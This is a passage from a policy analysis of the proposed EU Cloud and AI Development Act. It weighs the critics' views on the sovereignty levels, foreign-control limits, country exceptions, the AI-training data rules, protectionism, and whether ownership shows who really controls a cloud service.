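In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) expect the bill to preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 because those activities do not contribute to public order. They also warn that the common levels could keep governments from setting stricter rules.

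One reply is that many of these activities do not need expensive protection. WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) gives event management, tourism campaigns and general administration as examples. The argument is convincing for tourism, but general administration can include sensitive records about staff and citizens. Warso and Irion reasonably suggest letting public bodies choose a higher level even when public order is not at stake.

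They also argue that level 2 leaves room for American cloud companies, but that depends on how auditors read the rules. Read strictly, the annexes require a foreign-controlled provider to be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to hand over data or disrupt the service. The provider must also tell the customer about any such request and confirm that it refused. A provider under an American secrecy order could not tell the customer without breaking American law, so few subsidiaries of American companies could pass on this reading. If auditors accept separate management, local staff and promises to challenge requests in court, most existing sovereign offers might qualify.

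The exception at level 3 raises a similar problem. It would let the Commission approve countries whose companies could then apply for that level despite the ban on foreign control. Under Article 18, an approved country must have no measures that can force a provider to disrupt its service or, in general, to enforce foreign sanctions. The United States has such powers and used export controls to stop a service in June 2026, so it is unlikely to qualify under the present text. Warso and Irion worry that the Commission might approve a country later under political pressure. They want the Commission to hold a public consultation and publish its reasons, which would make a lenient decision harder to defend.

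Their report also identifies a gap in the rules on AI training. The ban covers data generated by using the service and foreign-operated AI systems. It does not clearly cover all customer data or stop a provider from training its own models on that data inside the EU. A ministry could close this gap in its contract without waiting for Parliament.

### Protectionism and ownership

Peters (2026) attacks the bill from the other side in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. The European Parliamentary Research Service found a similar divide more widely, with several EU organisations supporting the bill and most complaints of discrimination coming from outside the EU.

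Supporters also have commercial interests. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecom companies, welcomed the common criteria and wanted the sovereignty requirements to be "ambitious but proportionate". It also asked for measures "that create real market opportunities for European providers". Its members compete with American cloud companies, though some also sell services built on American technology.

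The charge of protectionism is fair for parts of the bill. One of its stated aims is to raise European providers' market share by 2035, and Article 32 rewards the use of European technology. To win approval for level 3, a country must also open its cloud market and public tenders to EU companies. None of these provisions makes a service harder to switch off. The limits on foreign control, however, address a real security risk, even if the bill also protects domestic industry, because the American government has the power to issue the orders they guard against.

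A harder objection is that ownership is a poor proxy for control. A European-owned service may still depend on American technology, as Chavez points out, and its owner can change, as Solvinity's nearly did. Conversely, a foreign-owned company may have given up all technical access to a system it delivered, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's version of Claude.

CADA partly addresses this objection because its criteria cover contracts and loans as well as shares, and at level 4 they also cover influence over the software's development and security fixes. The position at level 3 is less clear. A note in the third annex indicates that a joint venture between an EU company and a foreign one can qualify, apparently for that level, but the same annex requires auditors to look for long supply agreements that amount to control. One auditor might decide that Thales controls S3NS because it owns most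 of the shares, while another might decide that Google's software gives it enough influence to count as control.

The assessment should still include ownership, but ownership alone does not prove to a buyer that the service can continue without foreign suppliers.

Excluding hardware makes that mistake easier. Warso and Irion want the law to assess critical hardware too, because hardware and software dependencies are closely connected. But if the law required European processors at level 4, no provider of advanced AI could reach that level today. The law could instead require providers to disclose where their processors come from and how long they could operate without new ones, and let each government decide how much of that risk to accept.
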